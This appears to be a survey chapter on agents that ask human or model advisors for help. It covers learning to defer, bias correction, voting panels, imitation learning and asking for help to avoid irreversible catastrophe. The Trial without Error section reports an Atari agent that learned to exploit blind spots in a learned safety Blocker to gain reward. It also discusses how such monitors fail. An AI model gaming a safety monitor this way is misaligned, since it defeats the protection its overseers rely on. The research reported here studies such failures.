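Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, show how much a system can lose by choosing between a machine's answer and an expert's. In their artificial task, two yes-or-no facts determine which of four labels, such as diagnoses, is right. The machine sees one fact, such as a pattern in a patient's vital signs, and the expert sees the other, such as something in the patient's history. Each can narrow the four labels to two and then has to guess, so each is right half the time. No rule that uses the machine's fact to choose between their answers can do better than 50%, but a model that receives both facts is right every time.

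The expert's wrong guesses are useful here too. Suppose the machine has narrowed the diagnosis to 1 or 2, and the expert has narrowed it to 1 or 3 and guesses 3. The guess is wrong, but if the machine has a model of how the expert works, it can use the guess to rule out 2 and 4, which leaves 1. Asking can therefore be worthwhile even when the advisor is no more accurate than the agent.

The *learning to ask* method trains a standard model that works alone and an enriched model that also receives the expert's input, which can be a verdict, a level of confidence, a test result or a written report. A third component decides whether to request this input before it is available. The best rule is to request input when the enriched model's expected loss is lower than the standard model's by more than a threshold, which the designer raises until the share of requests fits the budget.

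Pugnana and colleagues tested this on about 4,400 chest X-rays that at least three physicians had checked for four conditions. The task was to decide whether the patient was healthy. When a simulated expert gave only a verdict, learning to ask did no better than deferral. When the enriched model received the share of physicians who had reported each condition, accuracy was up to about 5% higher than with deferral. The system beat both the expert alone and the machine alone only when it asked about at least 95% of the images.

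The comparison gives the richer input an advantage, because those shares pool several physicians' opinions while the simulated verdict represents one. So it doesn't show that a single physician who stated a confidence for each condition would help as much. Still, the result suggests an agent should ask what the advisor sees and how sure they are, as well as what they would do.

The order of training matters if the advisor may be unavailable. When the researchers trained the enriched model first, the system relied on it too much and the standard model remained weak. Penalizing the system for asking during training raised accuracy by up to about 16% when it could ask about only a tenth of the images. Training all the parts together avoided the problem without a penalty.

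The system can also give information to the expert. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the system chooses both an expert and what extra material to give that expert, such as retrieved documents. An expert who does worse unaided can be the best choice if the right document corrects most of their mistakes.

Another option is to ask the advisor for a list of plausible answers. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), a person proposes a list, and the AI removes unlikely answers and adds likely ones the person missed. The designer sets a maximum rate at which the AI may drop right answers the person listed, and a minimum rate at which it must add right answers the person missed. The method uses past cases to set a separate threshold for each, and both limits hold on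 average if new cases resemble the past ones. To recover 90% of missed right answers, it needs at least nine past cases in which the person missed the right answer. With fewer, it adds every possible answer to the list, which is uninformative but doesn't hide the lack of evidence.

### Correcting an advisor's predictable errors

When the answer is a number, an agent can sometimes correct an advisor's consistent error. Suppose an agent's own temperature forecasts have an average squared error of 4. A weather model tracks daily changes closely but runs 3 degrees too high, with a small random error, so its average squared error is 10. A deferral rule would never use it. If the agent subtracts the 3 degrees, the model's average squared error falls to 1, and the forecast is worth requesting whenever the query adds less than 3 to the agent's loss.

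The agent has to learn this correction from the answers it requests. If it has so far learned to subtract only 1 degree, the corrected forecast still has a squared error of 5 and looks worse than no forecast. If the agent stops asking at this point, it never finishes learning the correction.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm designed to avoid this. Before each query, the algorithm fixes a formula for adjusting the expert's answer based on how far that answer is from the agent's own prediction. The formula can remove a constant bias, stretch or shrink the disagreement, and make some nonlinear adjustments. It blends a correction learned from that expert's history with one learned from all the experts, which provides a starting point for a new expert. When choosing which expert to ask, the algorithm accounts for the error from corrections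 it is still learning and favors experts whose corrected error could turn out to be low.

The researchers proved that the algorithm's regret over *T* rounds grows at most in proportion to √*T* × log(*T* + 1), so its average regret per round shrinks toward zero. Regret compares the algorithm with an ideal system that knows all the probabilities and chooses the best expert and correction before it sees the answer. The proof requires known limits on the size of errors and disagreements, fixed models that describe each expert's best correction, and expected errors that are linear in features the agent can observe. If these models are only approximately right, the guarantee allows some regret per round that doesn't shrink.

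The tests used four data streams. Costs in the table are average squared errors plus fees. The fourth column gives the best of seven methods that use experts' answers unchanged.

| Stream | Experts | Never asking | Best with unchanged answers | With learned corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | Simulated | 0.109 | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Melbourne temperatures | Simulated sensors | 5.40 | 4.61 | 4.49 |
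| Jena temperatures | Trained models | 4.18 | 4.02 | 3.73 |
| Delhi temperatures | Trained models | 2.72 | 2.64 | 2.59 |

Corrections reduced the cost by between 2% and 7% compared with the best alternative. Most of this reduction seems to come from the corrections themselves, not from the special treatment of early errors, because a simpler rule for choosing experts did equally well on three of the four streams when the researchers gave it the same correction method. The algorithm responded sensibly to price. On the Jena data, it asked in 96% of rounds at the lowest fee and in 0.1% when the fee was 50 times as high, and it had the lowest cost at all six fees tested.

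These results don't carry over directly to irreversible errors. In the forecasting problem, the agent sees the true temperature after every round, even when it didn't ask, and buying a forecast doesn't change the weather. But an agent that stops before a dangerous action never finds out whether the action would have done harm, and one that follows advice changes what happens next. The guarantee also bounds total loss, so it permits bad errors early on while the agent is learning. The bound grows with the square of the largest possible error, which makes it almost useless if one error can be a catastrophe.

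An agent could learn the corrections in advance from recorded cases with known outcomes. But a bias found in ordinary cases may not hold in rare ones. If the weather model forecasts 3 degrees too high on most days but too low in a heat wave, subtracting 3 degrees makes its most important forecasts worse.

### Second opinions

If three advisors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. This is the chance that all three are right, 0.343, plus the chance that exactly two are, 0.441. In the running example, errors on the 500 requests would fall from 150 to 108. The agent can get the same result with fewer consultations by asking the third advisor only when the first two disagree, which happens on 42% of requests.

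If advisors choose independently between two options and each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35% of the time and the majority of five 32%. Voting amplifies the advisors' tendency to be right or wrong, so it does harm wherever most of them are usually wrong. A panel with an excellent average record can therefore be worse than a single member on the cases the agent sends it.

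When advisors differ in accuracy, a vote should weight each one by log(*q*/(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the chance that the advisor is right. This weighting follows from Bayes' rule and is the best possible if the advisors' errors are independent. An advisor who is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85, and one who is right 94% of the time gets 2.75. A designer who mistakes a 70% advisor for a 94% one therefore gives that advisor more weight than three correctly rated 70% advisors combined.

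Shared errors limit how accurate a panel of advisors can be. Suppose each advisor is right 70% of the time on both halves of a set of requests. On one half they all give the same answer, and on the other their errors are independent. A majority vote of three advisors is then right 74% of the time overall, and no number of advisors can exceed 85%. This limit matters in practice when the advisors are models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of the best model from each of seven families was worth only 1.93 independent votes. The best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

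More sophisticated ways of combining the models' votes recovered little of the loss. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a simple majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and an accuracy-weighted vote 72.2%. A standard method that infers each model's reliability from how often the models agree did worse, at 70.7%, presumably because it counted shared errors as evidence of reliability. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that weighted voting can fall short of the best possible rule when hidden factors affect all the models at once.

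A majority vote is also the wrong standard when one kind of error is much worse than the other. An agent can instead require every advisor to approve before it takes an action that may be dangerous. Suppose each advisor misses 30% of dangers and wrongly objects to 10% of safe actions. The last column again assumes that the advisors respond as a single advisor would in half the cases.

| What the agent requires | Safe actions blocked, independent errors | Dangers approved, independent errors | Dangers approved, partly shared errors |
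|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by one advisor | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Approval by two of three | 3% | 22% | 26% |
| Approval by all three | 27% | 3% | 16% |

If advisors err independently, requiring unanimous approval blocks nearly all dangerous actions but also many safe ones. Six times as many dangerous actions get through when the advisors share some of their errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that such dependence can change how many approvals a committee should require, and that the dependence may differ between good and bad cases. A designer who measures how often advisors err together on safe actions may therefore learn little about how often they all miss the same danger.

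## Training on answers that are worst in the hard cases

An agent that asks for help usually keeps the answers and trains on them so it can handle similar cases alone later. A mistake by the advisor then does harm in the original case and in every similar case the agent later decides without asking.

### How selective asking spoils the training data

In the running example, the advisor is wrong on 6% of all cases but on 30% of requests. If the agent trains on the answers to its 500 requests, 150 of its labels are wrong, compared with about 30 for 500 random cases.

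The harm these errors do depends on how they are distributed. Suppose the 500 requests cover ten kinds of case, 50 of each, with two options per request, and the agent learns whichever answer it hears most often for each kind. If the advisor errs at random on 30% of every kind, the most common answer is almost certainly right for each, and the agent becomes far more accurate than its advisor. If the advisor is always right on seven kinds and always wrong on three, the training data still contain 150 errors, but the agent learns the wrong answer for those three kinds. Because the advisor's answers never vary, the agent also becomes confident in these mistakes and stops asking.

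In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) tested in simulation whether errors concentrated in hard cases cancel the benefit of asking about those cases. Uy started a simple classifier with 20 correct labels and added 100 more, either for randomly chosen cases or for those where the classifier was least certain. The tests used data on breast tumors, banknotes and signals from a gamma-ray telescope. In one condition, every added label had the same chance of being wrong, while in the other, the overall error rate was the same but more of the errors were in hard cases.

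With correct labels, asking about uncertain cases raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points, averaged over training. On the tumor data, at six of the eight error rates tested, errors concentrated in hard cases reduced this advantage by about one percentage point more than evenly spread errors did. The other two datasets showed no such effect. Uy then spread errors evenly but gave the classifier as many wrong labels as it had received when errors were concentrated in hard cases. With the number of wrong labels matched, the concentrated errors did no more damage than the evenly spread ones, so the number of wrong labels seems to matter more than where they fall.

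Asking about uncertain cases never did worse on average than asking at random, even when 30% of all labels were wrong. This is good evidence that selective asking can tolerate a lot of noise, but the simulated labeler was easier to learn from than many real ones. Its chance of error stayed below 45% on every case, and its errors were independent, so it had no systematic mistakes for the classifier to learn. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (Totakura, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to simulated labelers in general and tests eight methods on answers from real people, who could be wrong or refuse to answer.

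Even with a perfect advisor, training on uncertain cases can improve an agent's average performance while making it worse at the strict settings a designer would choose when one kind of error is much more harmful. Uy found this in telescope data, where mistaking background noise for a gamma ray is the worse error. With correct labels, asking about uncertain cases improved balanced accuracy by 1.1 points. But when Uy set the classifier to let through at most 1% of the background, the share of gamma rays it detected was 3.2 points lower than for a classifier trained on random cases. At a limit of 10%, it was 9.2 points lower.

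### When the labeler errs near the boundary

*Active learning* is the study of which cases a learner should ask about. For a yes-or-no question, the most informative cases lie near the *decision boundary*, where the right answer switches. Suppose an agent has to learn the threshold above which the level of a substance in the blood means a patient needs treatment. Asking about a patient far from the threshold teaches the agent almost nothing, so it asks about patients close to the threshold, whom doctors also find hard to classify.

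The obvious remedy is to ask several times and take the majority answer. If the answers are independent and each is right with probability *q*, above one half, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the majority is right with at least 95% probability after ln(20)/(2(*q* − ½)²) answers. An exact calculation shows that fewer answers are enough.

| Accuracy of each answer | Answers needed according to the guarantee | Answers needed by exact calculation |
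|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17 | 7 |
| 70% | 38 | about 15 |
| 55% | about 600 | about 270 |

The number of answers needed rises steeply near the boundary, quadrupling each time the advisor's edge over guessing halves. In the running example, 15 answers to each of the 500 requests would be 7,500 answers, three quarters as many as the advisor would give by deciding all 10,000 cases.

Asking one advisor repeatedly has the same weaknesses as taking a vote among several. A radiologist who misreads a shadow will probably misread it again. Even if the answers were independent, if each were right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 would be right about 2% of the time. The agent would treat the majority answer as well checked when it was almost certainly wrong.

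An advisor who admits uncertainty can save most of this effort. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, studied labelers who may make more mistakes and decline to answer more often as cases get closer to the boundary. Their algorithm searches for the boundary between two limits, such as the lowest and highest possible blood levels. It asks repeatedly about the points one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way along. If the answers at the first point are mostly "no treatment", the boundary must lie above it. If the labeler declines significantly more often at the middle point than at the first, the boundary must be closer to the middle point than to the first. Either result lets the algorithm discard a quarter of the remaining range, so 14 rounds narrow it to less than a fiftieth of its original size.

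A learner can use refusals to locate the boundary even when the labels there are close to random. Suppose the error rate rises steadily toward 50%, and the refusal rate toward 100%, as cases approach the boundary. With an earlier method, locating the boundary ten times as precisely could take about a thousand times as many questions. Yan and colleagues reduced this to about ten times as many, and their algorithm doesn't need the error or refusal rates in advance.

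This works only if refusals become steadily more common toward the boundary. If the labeler refuses equally often across a wide band of cases, the agent can't use the refusals to locate the boundary within that band and has to rely on the labels. A labeler who guesses instead of admitting ignorance removes the signal from refusals. The method also assumes that wrong answers never outnumber right ones, so it doesn't protect against a systematic mistake.

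### Learning where a weak labeler goes wrong

If a better but more expensive advisor exists, the agent can learn when to use it. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) gives the example of medical images that either an experienced physician or a less reliable resident could label. A natural plan is to train a *difference classifier*, which predicts where the resident would disagree with the physician, and to ask the physician only in those cases.

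Zhang and Chaudhuri showed that the natural plan can fail however much data the agent collects. When the difference classifier misses a disagreement, the resident's wrong label enters the training data. If the classifier keeps missing the same kind of disagreement, more data reinforces the error. They therefore train the classifier to keep such misses below a strict limit and, within that limit, to send as few cases as possible to the physician.

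Suppose the resident is wrong on 150 of 500 requests, and the difference classifier catches 120 of these errors but also flags 35 correct answers. The physician then labels the 155 flagged cases instead of all 500, and the share of wrong labels falls from 30% to 6%. The agent can probably learn despite the 30 remaining errors if they are scattered, but if they all involve the same rare disease, it will learn to misdiagnose that disease.

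Training a difference classifier to be accurate everywhere would take many of the physician's labels. Zhang and Chaudhuri avoid this by training it only on cases whose labels the agent can't yet infer. At each stage, the agent keeps track of every rule that fits the answers so far. If these rules all agree on a case, it infers the label without asking anyone. It asks both labelers about a sample of the remaining cases, trains a new difference classifier on the results, and uses it to decide whom to ask about the rest. The difference classifier has to be reliable on fewer cases as the rules come to disagree on fewer of them.

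The method saves expert labels if the weak labeler is right about some share of the cases near the boundary. If the weak labeler is mostly wrong there, the agent asks the expert more often, and in the worst case the method saves no labels. The method also assumes that some difference classifier of the chosen type misses few disagreements between the weak labeler and the expert. *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (Chen, 2022) removed this assumption with an algorithm that doesn't need to know the weak labeler's accuracy beforehand. Both approaches still need an expert who is reliable on the hard cases, and for a rare danger there may be no such person.

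*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) proposes sending the most uncertain cases to the most accurate labelers and limiting the expected noise in each batch of questions. This is sensible, but it gives the less accurate labelers mostly easy cases, which inflates their scores. A designer who wants to compare labelers fairly has to give all of them some of the same cases.

### Imitating an advisor step by step

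In tasks such as driving, each action affects what the agent sees next. The simplest way to learn such a task from an advisor is *behavior cloning*, in which the agent trains on a record of what the advisor did in each situation. If the agent later makes a small mistake, it can reach a situation that the advisor never got into. It has no example to follow there, so it is likely to make another mistake.

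Suppose a task has 100 steps, the agent has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, and it never recovers from its first one. On average, it will go wrong on 37 of the 100 steps. If it recovered from each mistake immediately, it would go wrong on only one. In general, if an agent miscopies the advisor in a fraction *ε* of the situations the advisor meets, its total loss over *T* steps can exceed the advisor's by as much as *T*²*ε*.

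*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, a method for stopping errors from compounding in this way. The agent first trains on the advisor's demonstrations. Then it performs the task itself, and the advisor says what they would have done in each situation the agent reached. The agent adds these corrections to all its earlier data, retrains and tries again. After several rounds, its training data cover the situations that its own mistakes lead to.

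Under certain conditions, the cost of the resulting agent is at most

cost of the advisor + *uTε* + a constant

where *ε* is now the rate of copying errors in the situations the agent itself reaches, and *u* is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the advisor takes over immediately afterwards. If the advisor can always recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*². But if one wrong action can lead into a trap, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than for behavior cloning. Collecting the corrections is also dangerous in that case, because the agent has to make its mistakes before anyone can correct them.

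The first term in the bound is the advisor's own loss, which neither method reduces. An agent that perfectly copies an advisor who is wrong 30% of the time is also wrong 30% of the time. DAgger may collect worse answers than behavior cloning, because the advisor must label situations that a competent person would never have entered, such as a car already halfway off the road. Ross and colleagues assume that the advisor's answer is the right target everywhere.

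More recent work has found conditions under which corrections aren't needed. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) showed that with the loss commonly used to train language models, behavior cloning can match DAgger's guarantees if the agent can represent the advisor's behavior exactly. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, found the same in practice on arithmetic puzzles and math problems. They made an expert by further training a copy of the student model, which ensured that the student could represent it. Training on the expert's written solutions brought the student up to the expert's level, and having the expert score the student's own attempts added nothing. When the solutions came from a source the student couldn't fully imitate, such as a much stronger model, training on them fell well short.

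Corrections can help in that second situation, even on tasks with a single step. Zhang and colleagues proved that corrections work if the expert's scores match the true goal or differ from it only in ways the student cannot copy. A weak advisor can easily violate this condition, since "always approve" is one of the simplest mistakes to learn.

*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that corrections can beat behavior cloning when the advisor's effort is counted per situation instead of per complete demonstration, provided that mistakes are easy to recover from. This is usually the relevant comparison for an agent that asks only occasionally, because it asks about individual situations.

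### Doing better than the advisor

If an advisor's errors are random, an agent can surpass the advisor just by learning the most common answer. If the errors are systematic, the agent needs another source of information about what is good to surpass the advisor.

One such source is a ranking. Someone orders several demonstrations from worst to best, the agent fits a reward function that explains the order, and it then looks for behavior that scores higher than the best demonstration. This assumes that the ranking is right and that whatever made one demonstration better than another remains good beyond the demonstrated range. If driving at 40 km/h ranks above driving at 30, and 30 above 20, the agent may conclude that 150 is better still. Fitting the reward function is safe, but searching for behavior that scores higher usually takes trial and error, or a simulator good enough to replace it.

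An agent can also learn from the reward itself. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, by Weihs, Jain and colleagues, combines reward with imitation for cases where the teacher knows something the agent can't observe. In one example, the agent faces four doors. The first needs a code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their positions change every time. The teacher knows where the 2 is and always opens that door. An agent that imitates the teacher can only pick one of the three at random, for an average reward of −2/3. It would do better to ignore the teacher and learn the code.

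Their method, ADVISOR, trains a second network to predict the teacher's action from what the agent can see. The agent imitates the teacher where the prediction is good and learns from reward where it is poor. Imitation gets a weight of *p* to the power *α*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the teacher's actual choice and *α* is a number the designer chooses. Learning from reward gets the rest. With *α* at 4, imitation gets 96% of the weight for an action the network predicts with 99% confidence, and about 1% for the choice among the three doors.

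ADVISOR did better than imitation alone, reward alone and simpler combinations across a range of navigation and coordination tasks. But it measures whether the agent can predict the teacher, not whether the teacher is right. If a teacher calls every faint tumor harmless, that answer is perfectly predictable, so the agent would imitate the mistake with nearly full weight. Where the teacher is unpredictable, the agent falls back on trial and error, which is unsafe if those are also the risky cases. In the door example, the agent has to try codes until it finds the right one.

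*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) relies even more on trial and error. Its method rewards the agent for exploring uncertain situations as well as for staying close to the expert, and it outperformed demonstrators on the tasks tested. According to the paper, this depends on the task itself rewarding novelty. The exploration reward is unsuitable where unfamiliar situations may contain traps, because a designer would want the agent to avoid them.

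In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025), the agent learns entirely from recorded answers, without trial and error. The demonstrator can behave in any way, but the designer must supply a list of possible reward functions that includes the true one. The agent gives each function a weight and chooses the answer with the highest weighted reward. When it sees the demonstrator's answer, it lowers the weight of functions that give that answer a low reward and raises the weight of functions that give its own answer a low reward. Raising those weights keeps the agent from settling on a function that rewards every answer.

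Their guarantee is that the agent will do nearly as well as the demonstrator, not better. Apart from constants, the shortfall after *m* demonstrations is at most

√(Δ log *R* / *m*) + log *R* / *m*

where *R* is the number of possible reward functions and Δ is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible average reward. With 1,000 functions and 95% confidence, the full formula requires about 3,100 demonstrations to come within 5 points of a demonstrator who is always right. For one who is right 70% of the time, it requires about 230,000, and the agent is then guaranteed only 65%. Real learning may need far fewer, but the formula shows how costly a flawed demonstrator can be. The guarantee is also an average over the cases in the data, so it allows the agent to fail completely on a rare kind.

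A flawed expert can also mislead an agent that assumes the expert is competent. *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that sees the results of an expert's choices and assumes that every choice was the best one. If the expert makes occasional mistakes, the agent still learns the truth, but more slowly. If an adversary supplies enough misleading results (how many depends on the problem), the agent ends up "confidently wrong", and its losses grow in proportion to time.

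In one proposed remedy, the agent learns about the environment and estimates how the expert chooses at the same time. At each step, it learns from either its own latest result or the expert's, depending on which it expects to reveal more about the best action. This assumes that the expert's habits stay the same and that the expert can't invent results. The agent also needs its own experience to check the expert, and it can't safely get that experience where one wrong action is irreversible.

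### Teaching a machine when to intervene

A system can learn from an advisor what to forbid instead of what to do. *Trial without Error*, by Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), tested this in three Atari video games. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched every frame. Whenever the agent was about to do something the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, the person blocked the action, substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these interventions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

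In *Pong*, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in *Space Invaders* it was shooting one's own defensive barriers. The agents learned both games without a catastrophe, whereas agents without oversight had more than ten thousand in each game. The *Pong* Blocker also worked on other agents, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

When the researchers penalized catastrophes without blocking them, the agents never stopped causing them. In *Pong*, the agent seemed to forget how bad a catastrophe was after avoiding one for long enough, and had to cause another to relearn it.

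In *Road Runner*, the catastrophe was dying on the first level, which can happen in many ways. The Blocker reduced deaths from 5 per 1,000 frames to 0.1. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level, so it was rewarded for finding deaths that the Blocker failed to prevent. After 16 million frames with an early version of the Blocker, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner to be killed. The Blocker didn't recognize the danger there, probably because the position looked so different from its training examples.

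Most of the improvement in *Road Runner* came from fixing the human's mistakes. With the early Blocker, the agent died twice per 1,000 frames. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the Blocker, which reduced deaths 20-fold. They could do this because they were able to review the frames without time pressure and see which labels were wrong. An advisor who believes a dangerous action is safe would not correct its label.

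The person's job was also fairly easy. Two of the researchers watched the agent, the games ran slowly enough for them to react, and they chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. In *Pong*, the agent attempted something catastrophic in about one observation in 166. At 0.8 seconds per observation, it took a little over four hours to collect the 120 examples that the Blocker learned from. If the agent had already been good at avoiding the forbidden zone and had tried to enter it only once in 100,000 observations, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. A person watching for something that rare would probably also miss many of the attempts, because of the low-prevalence effect.

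Saunders and colleagues suggested that the person could take breaks while the agent stays in familiar situations and return when it approaches a new one. They added that a program that decides when to call the person must never overlook a new kind of catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, which asks about unfamiliar states, is a later attempt at such a program. Commercial products such as Anthropic's coding agent now use automated blocking. In tests, that agent's check stopped most but not all dangerous actions, as the *Road Runner* Blocker did.

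## Asking for help when a mistake cannot be undone

An agent can meet a guarantee about average error and still make a few terrible mistakes while it learns. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, instead limits the agent's chance of ever causing a catastrophe, meaning any irreversible error. The paper proves that an agent can keep this chance close to the advisor's own chance while asking for help less and less often, provided the advisor behaves in a fairly regular way.

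### Surviving every round

In each round, the agent sees an input and either chooses an action itself or asks for help, in which case it does what the advisor would do. The payoff for a round is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in every round, even if the rounds are not independent. For example, three rounds with payoffs of 0.99, 1 and 0.9 give a chance of about 89%.

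The agent never sees the payoffs, so it learns only from the advisor's answers. For example, a driver who runs a red light and gets home safely doesn't know whether the risk of a crash was 1% or 20%. The advisor follows a fixed, possibly imperfect policy, which is a rule that gives one action for each input.

Regret is the logarithm of the advisor's chance of survival minus the logarithm of the agent's. A regret of 0.1 means that the agent's chance is about 90% of the advisor's.

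Standard theories of learning from a stream of inputs require only that the average regret per round shrink toward zero. This is far too weak when a mistake cannot be undone, because an agent that adds a risk of 1 in 1,000 in each of a million rounds has a tiny average regret but is practically certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues require the *total* regret to approach zero as the number of rounds, *T*, grows. Added risks accumulate from round to round, but the agent knows *T* in advance and can be more cautious from the start when *T* is larger. The share of rounds in which it asks for help must also approach zero.

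### Copying advice from similar cases

To ask less often, the agent has to reuse old answers on new inputs. The assumption that makes this safe is *local generalization*:

|*μ*(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − *μ*(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × distance between *x* and *x*′

Here *m*(*x*) is the advisor's action on input *x*, *μ*(*x*, *a*) is the payoff of taking action *a* on *x*, and *L* is a constant. In words, if the agent faces *x* and copies what the advisor did on a similar input *x*′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is almost the same as if it had asked about *x* itself.

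For example, if a doctor can safely leave alone a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the same is probably true of a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location. If *L* is 0.1 per millimeter, copying the answer from the first spot to the second changes the risk by at most one percentage point.

The risk might instead jump at exactly 3 mm. Plaut and colleagues answer that size in millimeters is then the wrong way to compare spots, and that a better description would place these two far apart. The agent needs to know how far each new input is from earlier ones, measured in a way that makes the inequality true, but it doesn't need to know the description itself or the value of *L*.

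Local generalization is a condition on the advisor as well as on the world. Suppose that the payoff of each action changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, and that the advisor always picks the safest action. The advisor's choice on *x*′ is then at least as safe there as the action it would pick on *x*. Each action's payoff differs between *x* and *x*′ by at most *L* times the distance, so copying the advisor's choice from *x*′ to *x* lowers the payoff by at most 2*L* times the distance. This argument fails if the advisor sometimes picks a worse action.

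### Why occasional requests can fail

Local generalization alone isn't enough to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues proved that for any agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds, some environments make a catastrophe almost certain as *T* grows, even if the advisor would never cause one.

In their construction, each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The range is divided into *f* equal sections. Within each section, one action is always safe. The other is safe at the section's edges, but its risk rises to a small peak of *L*/(2*f*) in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, a separate coin flip can determine which action is always safe in each section without violating local generalization. An answer about one section then gives no information about any other.

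Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 requests and 20,000 sections, and *L* is 1. At least half the sections never receive a request. About 500,000 rounds fall in those sections, and the agent guesses wrong in about 250,000 of them. Each wrong guess carries a risk of at most 1 in 40,000, and 1 in 80,000 on average, so together they produce about 3.1 expected catastrophes. The agent's chance of survival is about 4%, while the advisor would certainly survive.

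The proof needs an intermediate number of sections. If there are too few, the agent can ask about every one. If there are as many sections as rounds, each wrong guess adds so little regret that the total is only about *L*/8, however large *T* is. With a number in between, the proof shows that regret is at least proportional to *L* × √(*T*/(*Q* + 1)), where *Q* is the expected number of requests. If *Q* grows more slowly than *T*, this lower bound increases without limit.

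The construction needs more sections as *T* grows, so the advisor's policy becomes more and more complicated. But a simple policy isn't enough to protect the agent if local generalization fails. Suppose the range has 100,000 sections, the advisor takes action 1 in one hidden section and action 0 everywhere else, and any other action is fatal. With 10,000 requests, the agent has at most a 10% chance of asking about the hidden section. About ten of the million rounds will fall in that section, so the agent will almost certainly have to act there. Its chance of catastrophe is therefore about 90% or more. The positive result assumes both local generalization and an advisor whose policy is simple enough to learn.

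### The algorithm

The agent starts with a class of policies that includes the advisor's. One measure of how simple this class is is its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the policies can produce every combination of two actions. Rules of the form "treat every patient above a certain blood level" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule treats the patient with the lower level but not the one with the higher level. The main result requires a finite VC dimension and inputs that are not too concentrated on a few special cases. Another version allows any sequence of inputs but requires a stricter kind of simplicity, which even these threshold rules lack.

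The agent makes a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class and gives each the same weight. In the version from *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, each round then has four steps:

1. The policies on the list vote on the current input. The agent draws a proposed action at random, with probabilities given by the weight behind each action.
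2. The agent looks through its record of past requests for those in which the advisor chose the proposed action. If the closest one is farther away than a set threshold, the agent asks, follows the answer and adds it to the record.
3. If there is a close enough match, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. In either case, with a small fixed probability, the agent uses the advisor's answer to update the weights, asking for it if necessary. Every policy that disagreed with the advisor has its weight cut to about 37% of what it was, before the weights are rescaled.

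The second step compares only requests with the same action. Suppose the advisor recalled a patient with a 3 mm spot, and the agent's policies now propose ignoring a 3.1 mm spot. The earlier case is close, but the advisor didn't ignore that spot, so the agent asks for help.

The random requests teach the agent to predict the advisor, which limits how often it departs from what the advisor would have done. The distance check limits the harm from each departure, because the agent only takes an action that the advisor chose on a similar input. The added risk is at most the number of departures times *L* times the threshold.

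With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, the agent asks for help at random in about 3% of rounds and sets the threshold at 0.001. If we ignore constants and a factor for policy complexity, the agent departs from the advisor about 32 times. Each departure adds a risk of at most 0.001*L*, so the total is about 0.03*L*.

In general, if inputs have *n* dimensions, the bounds are, up to constant factors:

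regret: (*L*/*μ*₀) × *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)) × (*d* log *T* + 1/*σ*)

requests: *T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)) × (*d* + 1/*σ* + *D*ⁿ)

Here *d* is the VC dimension, *D* is the greatest distance between two inputs the agent meets, and *μ*₀ is the lowest possible payoff. The number *σ* is smaller when inputs can be more concentrated. As *T* grows, the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help both approach zero.

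For a single measurement, Plaut and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm whose bounds have no unknown constants. Suppose a doctor treats every patient who measures above some point on a scale from 0 to 1. If *L* is 1 and there are a million patients, the agent divides the scale into 10,000 intervals, asks about the first patient in each, and copies the doctor's answer for later patients in the same interval. Once an interval has had 100 patients, the agent splits it in half and asks again in whichever half has no answer yet.

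Only an interval that contains the doctor's switching point can mislead the agent. Before its first split, that interval adds at most 100 × 0.0001 of risk, or one percentage point. Each split halves this bound, so the half that contains the switching point adds at most half a point, then a quarter, and so on. The total is at most two percentage points, and the agent asks about no more than roughly 3% of patients. This guarantee depends on the doctor switching only once.

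### From avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards

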